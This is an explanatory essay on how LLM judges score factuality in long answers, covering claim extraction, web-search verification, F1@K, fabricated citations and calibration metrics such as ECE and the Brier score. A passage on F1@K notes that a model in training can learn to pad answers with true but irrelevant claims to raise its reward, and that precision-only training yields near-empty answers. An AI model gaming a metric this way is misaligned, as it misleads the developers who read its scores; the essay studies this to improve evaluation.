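A prompt like "Tell me a bio of Herman Leonard" has no single reference answer. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) split each biography into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and checked every fact against Wikipedia. Whole sentences were too coarse to grade because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of them mixed supported facts with unsupported ones.

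SAFE (2024) extended the approach beyond biographies. It searches Google instead of Wikipedia and adds steps that repair and filter the claims. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) then adapted the approach to text that mixes checkable statements with opinions, advice and examples. VeriScore is still in use. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs it with GPT-5, and *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare five ways of training models to be more accurate.

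Suppose a model writes the following passage, invented for illustration: "Herman Leonard opened his own studio in Greenwich Village in 1948. There he photographed jazz musicians. His pictures are like smoke you can hear."

FActScore would split the first sentence into roughly three facts: Leonard opened a studio, it was in Greenwich Village, and it opened in 1948. VeriScore keeps an event together with its time and place, so it would extract one claim. If the sentence gave the year as 1953 instead, FActScore would count two facts right and one wrong, while VeriScore would count the whole claim as unsupported. Scores from the two methods are therefore not comparable.

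Bad splitting distorts the score further. In one text, SAFE's extraction turned a single remark about Longwood House, a Napoleonic museum, into four overlapping claims, including "Longwood House is a place." Trivial claims like this are almost always true and raise the score. Other claims lose their meaning when a judge divides them. One of Song and colleagues' examples states that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 championship "solidified" his reputation as a martial artist. A judge could confirm the victory and the reputation separately without checking whether the victory contributed to the reputation. Splitting also varies from run to run. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers.

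Each claim must make sense on its own before a judge can search for evidence about it. "There he photographed jazz musicians" is useless as a search query because it names neither the man nor the place. It has to become "Herman Leonard photographed jazz musicians at his studio in Greenwich Village." FActScore skipped this step and produced claims such as "His notable film credits include The Game." SAFE rewrites vague claims in a separate step. VeriScore instead shows the model that extracts claims up to three sentences before the current one and one after it, so that the model can fill in names as it extracts each claim. If the model fills in the wrong name, it turns a true claim into a false one about someone else.

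**Dropping what nobody can check.** The sentence about smoke is a simile. A search would find no support for it, so a judge that kept it would count it as an error. VeriScore's prompt therefore tells the model to ignore opinions, advice and fiction. Three raters compared lists of claims from VeriScore and SAFE, and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements because they contained less uncheckable material. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SAFE because Song and colleagues left out its relevance check, which decides whether a claim is worth checking. They left it out to save time and money, and they say it also removes claims that could be verified. VeriScore's filter is also imperfect. Amatya and colleagues had two people examine 300 of its claims, and both agreed that 24 were not claims.

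**Searching.** VeriScore uses each claim as a Google query and keeps up to ten results, using only the title, link and short extract that Google displays for each. This works for statements that resemble an encyclopedia entry, but it fails on a claim such as "Japanese people encountered tigers in the form of stuffed animals before the Meiji era", because no extract mentions the stuffed tigers and the era together. The searches and model calls are also slow and expensive. Checking 400 answers from GPT-4o with prompted commercial models cost Song and colleagues $1,038, or about $2.60 per answer, so they also trained small open models for the job. *VeriFastScore* (2025) builds on VeriScore to create a faster method.

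A citation in the answer can't replace this step. Min and colleagues found that PerplexityAI, which searches the web and cites its sources, attached citations to 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones.

**Giving a verdict.** A language model reads the claim with its search results and decides whether the results support it. They must support every part of the claim, including the studio, the neighbourhood and "in 1948". If one source supports a part and another contradicts it, the claim is inconclusive. A search for Leonard's studio could easily return sources for both 1948 and 1949, and the claim would then fail even though it matches the reference answer.

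### When missing evidence counts as falsehood

Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against search results. The results supported 176 claims, contradicted 9 and were inconclusive for the other 135. Because contradictions were so rare, VeriScore merges them with the inconclusive claims into one label, "unsupported". For most claims with this label, therefore, the search was inconclusive.

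There is a good reason to treat unsupported claims the same as contradicted ones. If a model invents a street address for Leonard's studio, probably no web page contradicts it, so a judge that penalised only contradicted claims would miss most inventions. But the judge can't distinguish an invention from a true detail found only in an out-of-print book, so a model that knows obscure facts loses points for stating them.

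The human check by Amatya and colleagues suggests how often the judge is too strict. Where both annotators agreed, VeriScore was right on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. The annotators also counted a claim as unsupported if the evidence left it open, so its wrong rejections are mostly cases in which people thought the evidence was sufficient and the judge did not. The two annotators agreed with each other on only 78% of the claims, so the task is hard for people too. Amatya and colleagues conclude that the precision VeriScore reports is, if anything, too low.

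The verdict also depends on which source the judge checks. Checking the same biographies against their subjects' Wikipedia articles instead of the web lowered precision by about 20 percentage points for the models that wrote long answers, and changed the ranking of the methods. The article passages supported only two fifths of the claims that the web search had supported. Min and colleagues anticipated this problem and defined their score as support from a particular source, not as truth in general. They chose biographies and Wikipedia partly because they expected few conflicts and good coverage there. Even so, seven of the 30 unsupported facts they examined from PerplexityAI counted as errors only because a page didn't mention something it probably would have mentioned if it were true.

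### Precision, length and the choice of K

Once every claim has a verdict, the judge needs a single score. If an answer contains C claims and the evidence supports S of them, its precision is

P = S / C

FActScore averages this number over the biographies a model writes, excluding refusals. Each claim has equal weight, so a wrong birth year lowers the score as much as a wrong middle name.

If precision is the only measure, a model can score well by writing very little. FAITH, one of the training methods that Amatya and colleagues tested, produced the highest precision on biographies (0.374, against 0.351 for the untrained model). But its answers contained only 0.6 claims on average, because the training had pushed the model towards one-word answers.

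F1@K also takes the amount of information into account. Developers choose a number K of supported claims that a complete answer should contain. Recall is then

R = S / K, or 1 if S is larger than K

and the score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S = 0

The harmonic mean is low when either of the two numbers is low, so an answer needs both.

For example, a short biography of Leonard might make 10 claims, all of them true, and a long one might make 30, of which 25 are true. If the judge gets every verdict right, the short biography has a precision of 1 and the long one a precision of 25/30, or 0.833. With K = 20, the short biography's recall is 10/20 = 0.5, so its score is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.667. The long biography has more than 20 true claims, so its recall is 1 and its score is 2 × 0.833 × 1 / 1.833 = 0.909.

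| K | Short, 10 of 10 true | Long, 25 of 30 true | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.909 | Short |
| 12 | 0.909 | 0.909 | Tie |
| 20 | 0.667 | 0.909 | Long |
| 26 | 0.556 | 0.893 | Long |
| 100 | 0.182 | 0.385 | Long |

The short biography scores higher when K is below 12, and the long one when K is above 12. At K = 20, the long biography could contain 13 false claims out of 30 and still score higher than the short one, 0.680 to 0.667. A reader who wanted reliable facts would probably disagree with that ranking.

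These values of K are realistic. Amatya and colleagues use 20 for biographies, Song and colleagues use 26, and FactAlign, another training method in the comparison, uses 100. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims all tested models make in a domain, while *Only Say What You Know* uses the median number of supported claims, which is lower whenever models make mistakes. In both cases, a model's score depends on which other models are in the test. Adding a few wordy models raises K and lowers the score of every concise answer. Amatya and colleagues found that such changes moved F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers, so they fixed K in advance.

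The effect shows up in real rankings. Two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 56.0 and 43.5 on average in VeriScore's tests, and Song and colleagues attribute the lower score to shorter answers (about 9 sentences instead of 16). They consider it debatable whether longer answers deserve the advantage, since facts later in a long answer are less accurate. K should depend on what the user asked for, but a median over models measures how much models usually write. A two-sentence summary of Leonard's life might need five claims, and the question about his studio needs one.

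Another weakness of F1@K is that it gives credit for true claims that have nothing to do with the question. When Amatya and colleagues removed irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on general instructions for the models that wrote long answers. They consider these drops an upper bound, because their filter also removed some relevant claims. A model in training can learn to add true but irrelevant claims to raise its reward. Reporting precision and the number of claims separately makes this easier to notice than a single score does.

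### Relying on the judge's memory

A judge without a reference answer or a search tool can rely only on its training. Min and colleagues tested ChatGPT as this kind of judge on biographies that people had already checked fact by fact. They gave it one fact at a time, followed by "True or False?", then repeated the test with relevant Wikipedia passages in the prompt. The table shows the scores in percent.

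| Author of the biographies | Human score | ChatGPT from memory | ChatGPT with Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5 | 82.1 | 47.6 |
| ChatGPT | 58.3 | 90.1 | 65.1 |
| PerplexityAI | 71.5 | 74.8 | 72.3 |

ChatGPT judged 90.1% of the facts in its own biographies to be supported, but people found support for only 58.3%. One likely reason is that the same errors in its training data affected both its writing and its judging. If a model writes the wrong birthplace because of such an error, it will probably confirm that birthplace when asked. But this can't be the only reason, because ChatGPT overrated InstructGPT's biographies by even more. InstructGPT also comes from OpenAI and may share some of the errors, or ChatGPT may tend to accept any plausible statement. ChatGPT's good result on PerplexityAI's biographies fits both explanations, because those facts came partly from web pages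 and were mostly right. Even a judge that accepted nearly all of them would have come fairly close to the human score.

A judge can get the average score roughly right without judging individual claims accurately. Working from memory, a smaller model based on LLaMA 7B gave ChatGPT's biographies a score of 50.5%, when random guessing would have given 50%. That score was still much closer to the human score than ChatGPT's own estimate was.

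Using a different model as the judge only helps if that model would answer differently. Suppose two companies trained their models on the Lucie Awards profile of Leonard. One model answers "1949", and the other, as judge, confirms it and would reject "1948". Ten such judges would all agree. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) mentions a related result from another study, in which three inexpensive judges repeated nearly all of the most confident errors of a fourth judge, JEV. JEV is a commercial typed decision model, like those Lukassen and colleagues tested.

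Li and colleagues also tested newer judges with and without evidence, using HaluEval, a collection of answers with labels that mark hallucinations. In the first test, the judge saw a short answer with a passage of evidence. In the second, it saw a summary with the document it summarised. In the third, it saw a general response to a user with no supporting material. Human labels marked half of the responses in the third test as containing a hallucination, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows how often each of three judges agreed with the labels, in percent.

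| Material for the judge | Items | JEV | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer and evidence | 3,000 | 87.3 | 86.1 | 88.9 |
| Summary and its document | 400 | 69.8 | 69.0 | 69.3 |
| General response only | 200 | 53.5 | 54.0 | 56.0 |

Without evidence, the judges did barely better than chance. With 200 items, the margin of error is about seven points, so even GPT-5.4's result is consistent with guessing. Li and colleagues conclude that none of the judges they tested is usable on this kind of text.

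Missing evidence isn't the only cause of the drop from the first row to the last. The responses in the last row are longer and cover different topics, and the judge had to give one verdict on the whole text instead of checking each claim. Some labels may also be wrong. For the short answers, a person rechecked 26 cases in which both JEV and GPT-6 Astra disagreed with the label, and found that the evidence contradicted or failed to support the label in 24. If the labels for the general responses are similarly unreliable, the judges did better than the table suggests. The third test also didn't include GPT-6 Astra, so we can conclude little from it about the strongest current models.

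Judges without a reference do better when they can compare a true answer with false ones, as in the factuality test by Malik and colleagues. With only one response to grade, the judges in Li and colleagues' third test were often wrong, and their confidence didn't indicate when they were guessing. They gave their verdicts an average probability of between 0.91 and 0.96. JEV was no more confident in its right verdicts than in its wrong ones, so a developer couldn't use its confidence to decide which answers to check with a search.

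## Fabricated specifics stated with confidence

The street address in answer B is a fabricated specific, an invented detail stated as fact. A model writes such a detail when it has no source and fills the gap with something that sounds right. Whether a detail is fabricated depends on where it came from, which a judge can't see, so the judge has to rely on indirect signs, mainly that the detail is precise and that no search turns it up.

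### How inventions differ from other errors

The examples in this table are illustrations.

| Fault | Example | Likely result of a search |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated specific | "at 41 Perry Street" | Nothing about the address |
| Ordinary mistake | "He opened it in 1949." | One source that agrees and others that give 1948 |
| Outdated fact | Last year's passport fee, given as the current one | An old page that agrees and a new one that doesn't |
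| Unsupported generality | "The studio changed portrait photography." | General praise that doesn't settle the matter |

Comparing an answer with a reference doesn't catch the invented address, and it can let an outdated fact pass if the reference is equally old. Wei and colleagues avoided the problem of outdated references in SimpleQA by using only questions whose answers don't change over time, so their benchmark can't detect outdated facts.

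For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and asylum support. Staff graded the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation surrounding the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented old policies or figures as current, and several presented a rule from one of the UK's four nations as if it applied in all of them.

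Full Fact's overview of recurring weaknesses doesn't mention invented details. That may reflect the questions, since official pages on voter ID give a model plenty to draw on. A judge that checked only for invented details would have missed most of what Full Fact found, and one that graded only a single day's answers would also have missed the inconsistency that gives the report its title.

### Why detail is convincing

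Specific detail is much weaker evidence of knowledge in a language model's answer than in a person's. Someone who can name the street where a photographer worked has probably read about him, so it's reasonable to trust that person on the year as well, but a language model can write a false address as easily as a true one.

Checking a citation takes far longer than writing one, and few readers will spend the time. For *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests models' citations, two postgraduate students checked a little over 120 claims from answers to research questions. This took them around ten hours, or about five minutes per claim, because they had to understand the cited papers first.

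Chen and colleagues reported in *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024) that automated judges favoured answers with fake references. Yin, Wu and colleagues ran a similar test on newer judges in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026). They built 500 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often involve common misconceptions. A language model added fabricated citations, names of institutions and scholarly jargon to the wrong answers and left the correct ones plain. In another 500 pairs, the wrong answer was assertive and the correct one hedged.

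The table shows how often each judge picked the correct answer, in percent. For the "warning" column, the judge's prompt included a warning about this bias. For the last column, the judge gave a verdict, checked it for bias, and then decided again.

| Judge | Assertive wrong answer | Invented sources | Invented sources, warning | Invented sources, second look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0 | 78.8 | 90.6 | 84.4 |
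| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4 | 71.2 | 82.8 | 82.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92.8 | 51.0 | 74.8 | 65.6 |

Tone alone rarely misled these judges, which suggests that the bias against hedging seen in older models such as Llama-3-8B has weakened. Invented sources misled them much more often. Yin and colleagues give no score for pairs in which both answers are plain, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the sources. But both sets of pairs come from the same collection of questions, and Opus 4.6 judged 99% of one set correctly. It probably would have judged most of the other set correctly too if the citations hadn't misled it.

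The second look supports this, as it corrected only 28 of the 106 pairs Opus 4.6 had got wrong, while the warning corrected 62. Typically, on its second look, the model identified the citation as fabricated and the claim as false, but still called its verdict unbiased because the wrong answer was relevant to the question.

The gains from the warning are harder to interpret because every invented source in this test belonged to a wrong answer. A judge that always chose the plainer answer would have scored 100%, so a warned judge might also mark down an answer with genuine sources. A judge has to look sources up to tell which are genuine.

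A label can have a similar effect without any citation. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), GPT-4o favoured answers labelled "expert" over those attributed to an ordinary person, a language model or an unknown author. It also favoured answers dated 2025 over those dated 1950. An invented citation such as "a 2025 study by Dr. Smith at MIT" names an expert and gives a recent date.

Citations don't always make a claim more believable. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) attached real and invented citations to true and false claims and tested how seven models responded to the claims, not how they graded answers. An invented citation on a true claim raised every model's error rate, by between 3 and 22 percentage points. GPT 5.4 mini's rate rose from 17.6% to 37.3%. On false claims, invented citations raised the error rates of three models and lowered those of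 three others, including Claude Haiku 4.5, perhaps because these last three treated the citation as a reason to doubt the claim. Real citations also increased errors on true claims in six of the seven models.

If judges react the same way, a developer should remove the citation before asking the judge whether the claim is true, and ask separately whether the source exists and supports the claim. Otherwise a bad citation can make a true claim look false or a false claim look true.

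### HalluHard and the two ways a citation can fail

HalluHard has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. The questions on research papers come from papers published up to 2023, half with more than 1,000 citations and half with 5 to 30. A language model generates two follow-up questions in the role of the user, so each conversation has three turns. Every question includes an instruction for the tested model to cite sources for its factual claims.

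For each claim, the judge then checks whether the cited source exists and the details of the reference are right, and whether the source supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. The judge searches in up to five rounds and stops when it has enough evidence. It can open web pages and PDFs, whereas VeriScore and SAFE rely on search extracts, which seldom include details from deep inside a paper.

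One failed claim in Fan and colleagues' paper cites the right paper for SimpleQA but describes the benchmark's questions as covering "time-sensitive knowledge", when the SimpleQA paper requires answers that don't change. A reader who looked up the reference would find a real paper on the right topic and might well not check the description against it.

Programming answers rarely cite anything, so the judge reads the whole response and fails it if it contains an invented package, import or function. For example, `read_jsonl` sounds like a function in the pandas data library but doesn't exist. Such inventions are comparatively easy to catch because whether a library has a function is a yes-or-no question.

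On the claims that the two students checked, the judge agreed with them on 97.0% of the references and 87.9% of the content. SAFE agreed with them on 94.0% and 81.8%. The students agreed with each other on 93.5% and 92.5%, so the judge's main weakness is deciding whether a source supports a claim. All these claims came from ten answers to research questions, and the judge may do better or worse on law and medicine.

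Averaged over the four fields, Claude Opus 4.5 had a hallucination rate of 60.0% without web search and 30.2% with it. GPT-5.2 Thinking had rates of 53.8% and 38.2%. The benefit of search varied a lot by field. For Opus 4.5, the rate on medical guidelines fell from 85.6% to 29.2%, while the rate on programming rose slightly, from 25.7% to 29.0%.

Fan and colleagues report the two kinds of failure separately for the research questions. The last column below is the total minus the reference failures, which leaves the claims whose source was fine but didn't support them. All figures are percentages of claims.

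| Model | Any failure | Reference failure | Content failure | Good reference, unsupported content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0 | 38.6 | 83.9 | 45.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 29.6 | 7.0 | 29.5 | 22.6 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 75.3 | 28.1 | 73.8 | 47.2 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 52.6 | 6.4 | 51.6 | 46.2 |

Search removed most bad references from both models' answers. But for GPT-5.2 Thinking, the share of claims with a good reference but unsupported content barely changed. A judge that only checked that sources existed would have wrongly passed nearly half of this model's claims. One likely cause is that GPT models cite more research papers, many of them PDFs the models couldn't open, while Claude cites more encyclopedic pages.

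A true claim can fail because the model cited the wrong paper for it, so these rates don't measure how often the models were wrong. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* nonetheless describes the result for Opus 4.5 with search as incorrect information in nearly a third of all cases. The judge also leaves out claims that have no citation, so outside the programming questions, an invented detail without a source wouldn't count against a model. The models date from 2025, so current ones may do considerably better.

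Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later in the conversation, and hallucination rates rose from turn to turn in the fields that required citations. A judge that grades only the last answer can't tell whether a false reference is new or repeated.

### Little-known but real subjects

Fan and colleagues also asked 350 short questions to find out when models invent details and when they abstain. The questions about art and research used the same templates for artworks and papers that didn't exist as for real but obscure ones, such as works by lesser-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations.

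The models abstained more often when the subject was fictitious and hallucinated more often when it was real but obscure. The researchers suggest this is because an obscure subject appears somewhere in the training data, while a fictitious one does not. HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard* describes this as a "dangerous middle zone", in which a question seems answerable and the model fills in missing specifics with the most likely details. A question about Leonard's studio could fall into that zone for a small model that has seen his name a few times. The model might know that he photographed jazz musicians in New York, and supply a typical Greenwich Village street and postwar year.

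On their own, questions about fictitious subjects are a poor test of fabrication. A model can pass by declining to answer when a name is absent from its training data, and still invent a birthplace for a real sculptor mentioned there only twice.

### Checking the most specific claims first

A judge with a limited budget has to choose which claims to check. HalluHard's judge picks five at random from each response. That is a good way to estimate how often a model hallucinates, because every claim has the same chance of selection. It is less good at catching inventions in a particular answer. If an answer contains 20 claims and two are inventions, a random sample of five misses both with probability

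(15 × 14) / (20 × 19) ≈ 0.55

To catch fabrications, a judge should therefore start with the claims that are hardest to get right by guessing, such as citations, quotations, exact figures and addresses. In answer B, the judge would check 41 Perry Street and 1953 before checking that Leonard had a studio, which the question already implies. It can check "He photographed jazz musicians" later, because even a model with little information about Leonard could get that right.

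The failure rate among specific claims will be higher than the rate for the whole answer, so a developer shouldn't report it as the model's hallucination rate. One solution is to spend part of the budget on specific claims and the rest on a random sample, and keep the two results separate.

### When the search finds nothing

VeriScore merges contradicted and inconclusive claims, but separating them gives a developer more information. In answer B, the reference answer shows that the year 1953 is wrong, but a search for 41 Perry Street would probably find nothing, which makes the address only suspect.

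How suspicious an empty search should make the judge depends on how good the records are. Suppose a claim has probability p of being true before the search, and a search finds support for a share s of the true claims of that kind. If it never finds support for false ones, the probability that a claim is true after an empty search is

p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p)

If a claim has a 70% chance of being true (p = 0.7) and a search finds no support for it, the updated probability depends on s, the chance that the search would find support for a true claim. For a published court decision, s might be 0.95, and the probability falls to about 10%. For the address of a photographer's studio in the 1940s, s might be 0.3, and the probability falls only to 62%. A judge that marked both claims false would usually be right about the court decision and wrong about the address. A developer can estimate s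 by running the search on claims of the same kind that people have confirmed.

The main objection to treating unverifiable claims as false is that models lose points for true but obscure facts, which users often can't easily find elsewhere. Computer scientist Martin Monperrus tested models on his own biography, which he can check without a search. According to Monperrus, GPT-5.1 got two facts wrong, while qwen3-235b-a22b replied that there was no widely recognised figure of that name. He accepts that reply as correct because he isn't a public figure, but counts the lack of biographical information as a different kind of failure. A judge that penalised every unconfirmed detail would favour that reply over a biography of true but poorly documented facts.

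One response is to have the judge search more thoroughly before it labels a claim unverifiable. HalluHard's judge reads full texts and agreed with people on content more often than SAFE did, so some claims that look unverifiable are just missing from search extracts. But reading full texts doesn't help the judge check a fact recorded only in a private archive.

Developers can also require the model to give a source for each claim, as HalluHard does. Without a source, a user has no more reason to believe a true address than a false one. This requirement works best for models with a search tool. A model without one may remember a fact correctly but not where it read it, and may then invent a source to meet the requirement. When Opus 4.5 couldn't search, more than a third of its claims on research questions had a bad reference.

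A third reply, based on the calculation above, is to penalize an empty search more where records are good and less where they are poor. But models also invent the most about obscure subjects, which lowers p. If only 30% of a model's addresses for 1940s studios are true, the probability that an address is true after an empty search is 23% instead of 62%. Most of the addresses a lenient judge accepted after an empty search would then be invented. I would keep "no evidence found" as a separate verdict that earns no credit, and reserve the full penalty for contradicted claims and for sources that should be easy to find but aren't.

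### Whether one invented citation fails the whole answer

HalluHard fails only the affected claim when a citation is bad in law, research or medicine, but in programming it fails the whole response for a single invented function. This makes sense because code that calls a missing function usually won't run.

Averaging over claims can be too lenient for prose. A legal memo with 30 claims, one of them an invented court case, would still score 97%, but a lawyer who filed it could be in serious trouble. The invented case also casts doubt on the other 29 claims, since the same model wrote them.

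Failing a whole answer for one invented claim penalizes long answers. If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being invented, an answer with five claims fails about 10% of the time and an answer with 30 claims about 45% of the time. The judge's errors also add up. HalluHard's judge disagreed with people on 3% of references. If all of those disagreements were false alarms, it would wrongly fail about 46% of answers that contained 20 genuine references.

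A compromise is to fail the answer only if its main conclusion depends on the invented source and a second check confirms that the source doesn't exist. Otherwise, the claim loses its credit and the answer can't receive the top grade. For example, if answer B had given the right year but cited an invented biography of Leonard for it, the reference answer would still confirm the year, and the judge would record the false citation separately. If the user had asked for a source, the answer should fail because the citation would be part of what they wanted.

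### Credit for a coarser answer

A model that isn't sure of a detail can leave it out or state it less precisely. Answer E, for example, gives the date as "In the late 1940s", which is true. A judge that gives E no credit encourages the model to guess a year instead.

More detail also creates more opportunities for error. When Fan and colleagues raised Opus 4.5's reasoning effort from low to high on the legal questions, its hallucination rate stayed at about 45%, but it cited 1,073 different sources instead of 734 and made 1,454 checkable claims instead of 1,184. The number of failed claims therefore rose from about 550 to about 650. GPT-5.2 also made more claims at high effort than with reasoning turned off, but its hallucination rate fell from 46.4% to 25.7%, so extra detail doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy.

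Fan and colleagues argue that checking a fixed number of claims per response keeps the comparison fair between models that write long responses and models that write short ones. This does stop a model from gaining by writing less, but it doesn't account for how informative each claim is. Five vague true claims therefore score better than four specific true claims and one specific false one.

Yona, Aharoni and Geva addressed this in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (2024) by grading against reference answers at several levels of detail. For Leonard's studio, a developer might, for example, give 1 point for "1948", 0.5 for "the late 1940s", 0.3 for "the 1940s" and nothing for "the twentieth century". The judge finds the most exact level the answer matches, so the developer no longer has to argue whether E is "nearly complete".

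Let p be the model's chance of getting the exact year right, q the chance that its coarser answer is true, and c the credit for the coarser answer. If wrong answers score zero, the coarser answer has the higher expected score when

c × q > p

Suppose a correct exact answer earns one point and a correct coarser answer earns half a point (c = 0.5). A model with a 40% chance of getting the year right and a 90% chance of being right about the late 1940s would average 0.40 points with the exact answer and 0.45 with the coarser one, so it should give the coarser answer. A model with an 80% chance of getting the year right would average 0.8 points with the exact answer and at most 0.5 with the coarser one, so it should name the year. A penalty for wrong answers would make the coarser answer the better choice for more models.

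Under this scheme, E earns 0.5 points. B earns nothing for 1953, and its address counts as unconfirmed. If B had read "1948, at 41 Perry Street", it would earn the full point for the year and nothing for the address, and the judge would flag the address for a further check.

Credit has to fall quickly as answers become less exact, or models will give answers too vague to be wrong. "The twentieth century" gets no credit because anyone who knew that Leonard photographed jazz musicians could have said it without knowing anything about the studio.

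## How a judge can measure calibrated uncertainty

A model that isn't sure of a year can give a vaguer date, as in answer E, or name the year and express doubt, as in answer C ("I think it was 1948, but I'm not certain"). A judge needs only a scale of partial credit to score the vaguer date. The doubt is harder to score because the right amount depends on how often the model is right when it uses that wording.

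### Calibration, discrimination and faithfulness

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct, measured over many answers. If a well-calibrated model states 70% confidence on each of 200 answers, about 140 should be correct. Discrimination is how much higher the model's confidence is on correct answers than on wrong ones. Faithfulness is how closely the confidence conveyed by an answer's wording matches the model's internal confidence, which researchers usually estimate by asking the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree.

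A judge can measure faithfulness without a reference answer, because faithfulness doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes "faithful" calibration from traditional calibration, which compares confidence with accuracy.

A model can have one of these properties and lack another. The four hypothetical models below each answer 100 questions and get 60 right.

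| Behaviour | Calibrated | Discriminates | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| States 60% every time, but on repeated asking some answers never change and others change constantly | Yes | No | No |
| States 99% on the 60 right answers and 90% on the 40 wrong ones, and repeats its answers at those rates | No | Yes | Yes |
| States 100% every time and never changes an answer | No | No | Yes |
| States 90% on half the answers and 30% on the rest, is right at those rates, and repeats its answers at those rates | Yes | Yes | Yes |

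The third model could have learned 1949 from the Lucie Awards profile. Its wording would then match its internal confidence, but the year would still be wrong according to the reference answer.

### Why a single answer can't be calibrated

Prompts for judges sometimes ask whether an answer is "well calibrated". A judge that reads one answer can't tell, for the following reasons.

1. Calibration compares a stated confidence with the share of correct answers among all answers at that confidence.
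2. One answer is either right or wrong, so the share for that answer alone is 0% or 100%.
3. A stated confidence between those extremes allows for both outcomes. If a model is calibrated at 60%, four in ten of its answers at that level are wrong.

If a model answers "I'm 60% sure it was 1953" and the year is wrong, a judge can record "60%" and "incorrect". A single answer, right or wrong, doesn't show whether the stated confidence was too high or too low, unless the model claimed 100% confidence and was wrong. With many such records, a program can compare confidence with accuracy.

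We can tell that the hedge in "I think Paris is the capital of France" is out of place because models almost never get this question wrong, which is a fact about many answers. Nobody has a comparable record for the year the photographer Leonard opened a studio. Asking the model that question 20 times shows how consistent it is, which helps to measure faithfulness, but it doesn't supply such a record, because the year the model settles on is still just right or wrong.

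A judge needs a fairly large number of answers to measure calibration. If a model's true accuracy is 60%, the share of correct answers in a sample of 100 will often fall anywhere between 50% and 70% by chance. Detecting a five-point gap between stated confidence and accuracy takes nearly 400 such answers. A judge that has to rate the calibration of a single answer will probably rate its tone instead, and some judges mark answers down for hedging.

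### Expected calibration error

The most common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). A program sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, for example 0–10%, 10–20% and so on. For each bin b, it takes the number of answers n_b, the share that are correct and the average stated confidence. With N answers in total,

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Suppose a model gives 50 answers with 90% confidence and gets 40 right, and gives another 50 with 60% confidence and gets 30 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.05.

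ECE can understate or overstate a model's calibration error. Suppose a model states 70% confidence in every answer and is right on 90% of history questions and 50% of legal ones. If the test has equal numbers of both, its ECE is zero, but a lawyer who relied on the 70% would be misled, so it makes sense to compute ECE separately for each subject. Small samples can make ECE too high. With only ten answers in each of ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated model will have an ECE of about 0.1 by chance.

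ECE also does not measure discrimination. A model could get a perfect ECE by always stating its average accuracy as its confidence, but that confidence would be useless for spotting hallucinations (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024, *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*).

### The Brier score

The Brier score is sensitive to both calibration and discrimination. Let c be the stated confidence in an answer, and let y be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The score is the average squared gap, and lower is better:

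Brier score = (1/N) Σ (c − y)²

Two models that are each right 60% of the time can both have an ECE of zero while stating different levels of confidence. Model 1 states 60% confidence in every answer. Model 2 states 90% on half its answers and 30% on the rest, and is right at those rates.

For Model 1, each right answer costs (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 and each wrong one costs 0.6² = 0.36:

0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24

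For Model 2, the average cost is different in each half:

- At 90%: 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09
- At 30%: 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21

Its Brier score is the average of these, 0.15. The two models are equally accurate and equally well calibrated, so the whole difference of 0.09 comes from discrimination.

The difference matters to a user who has time to check only half of 100 answers. With Model 2, the user can check the 50 answers at 30% and catch 35 of the 40 mistakes. With Model 1, the user has to choose at random and will catch about 20.

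The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is a separate measure of discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Model 1 scores 0.5, the same as guessing, and Model 2 scores about 0.81.

### Why the Brier score is proper

A proper scoring rule gives the best expected score to a model that states the probability it actually assigns to being right. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, write this condition in terms of two functions, one for the reward when the answer is right and one for the reward when it is wrong. For the Brier score, the rewards are −(1 − c)² and −c². If the true chance of being right is p, the expected cost of stating c is

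p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

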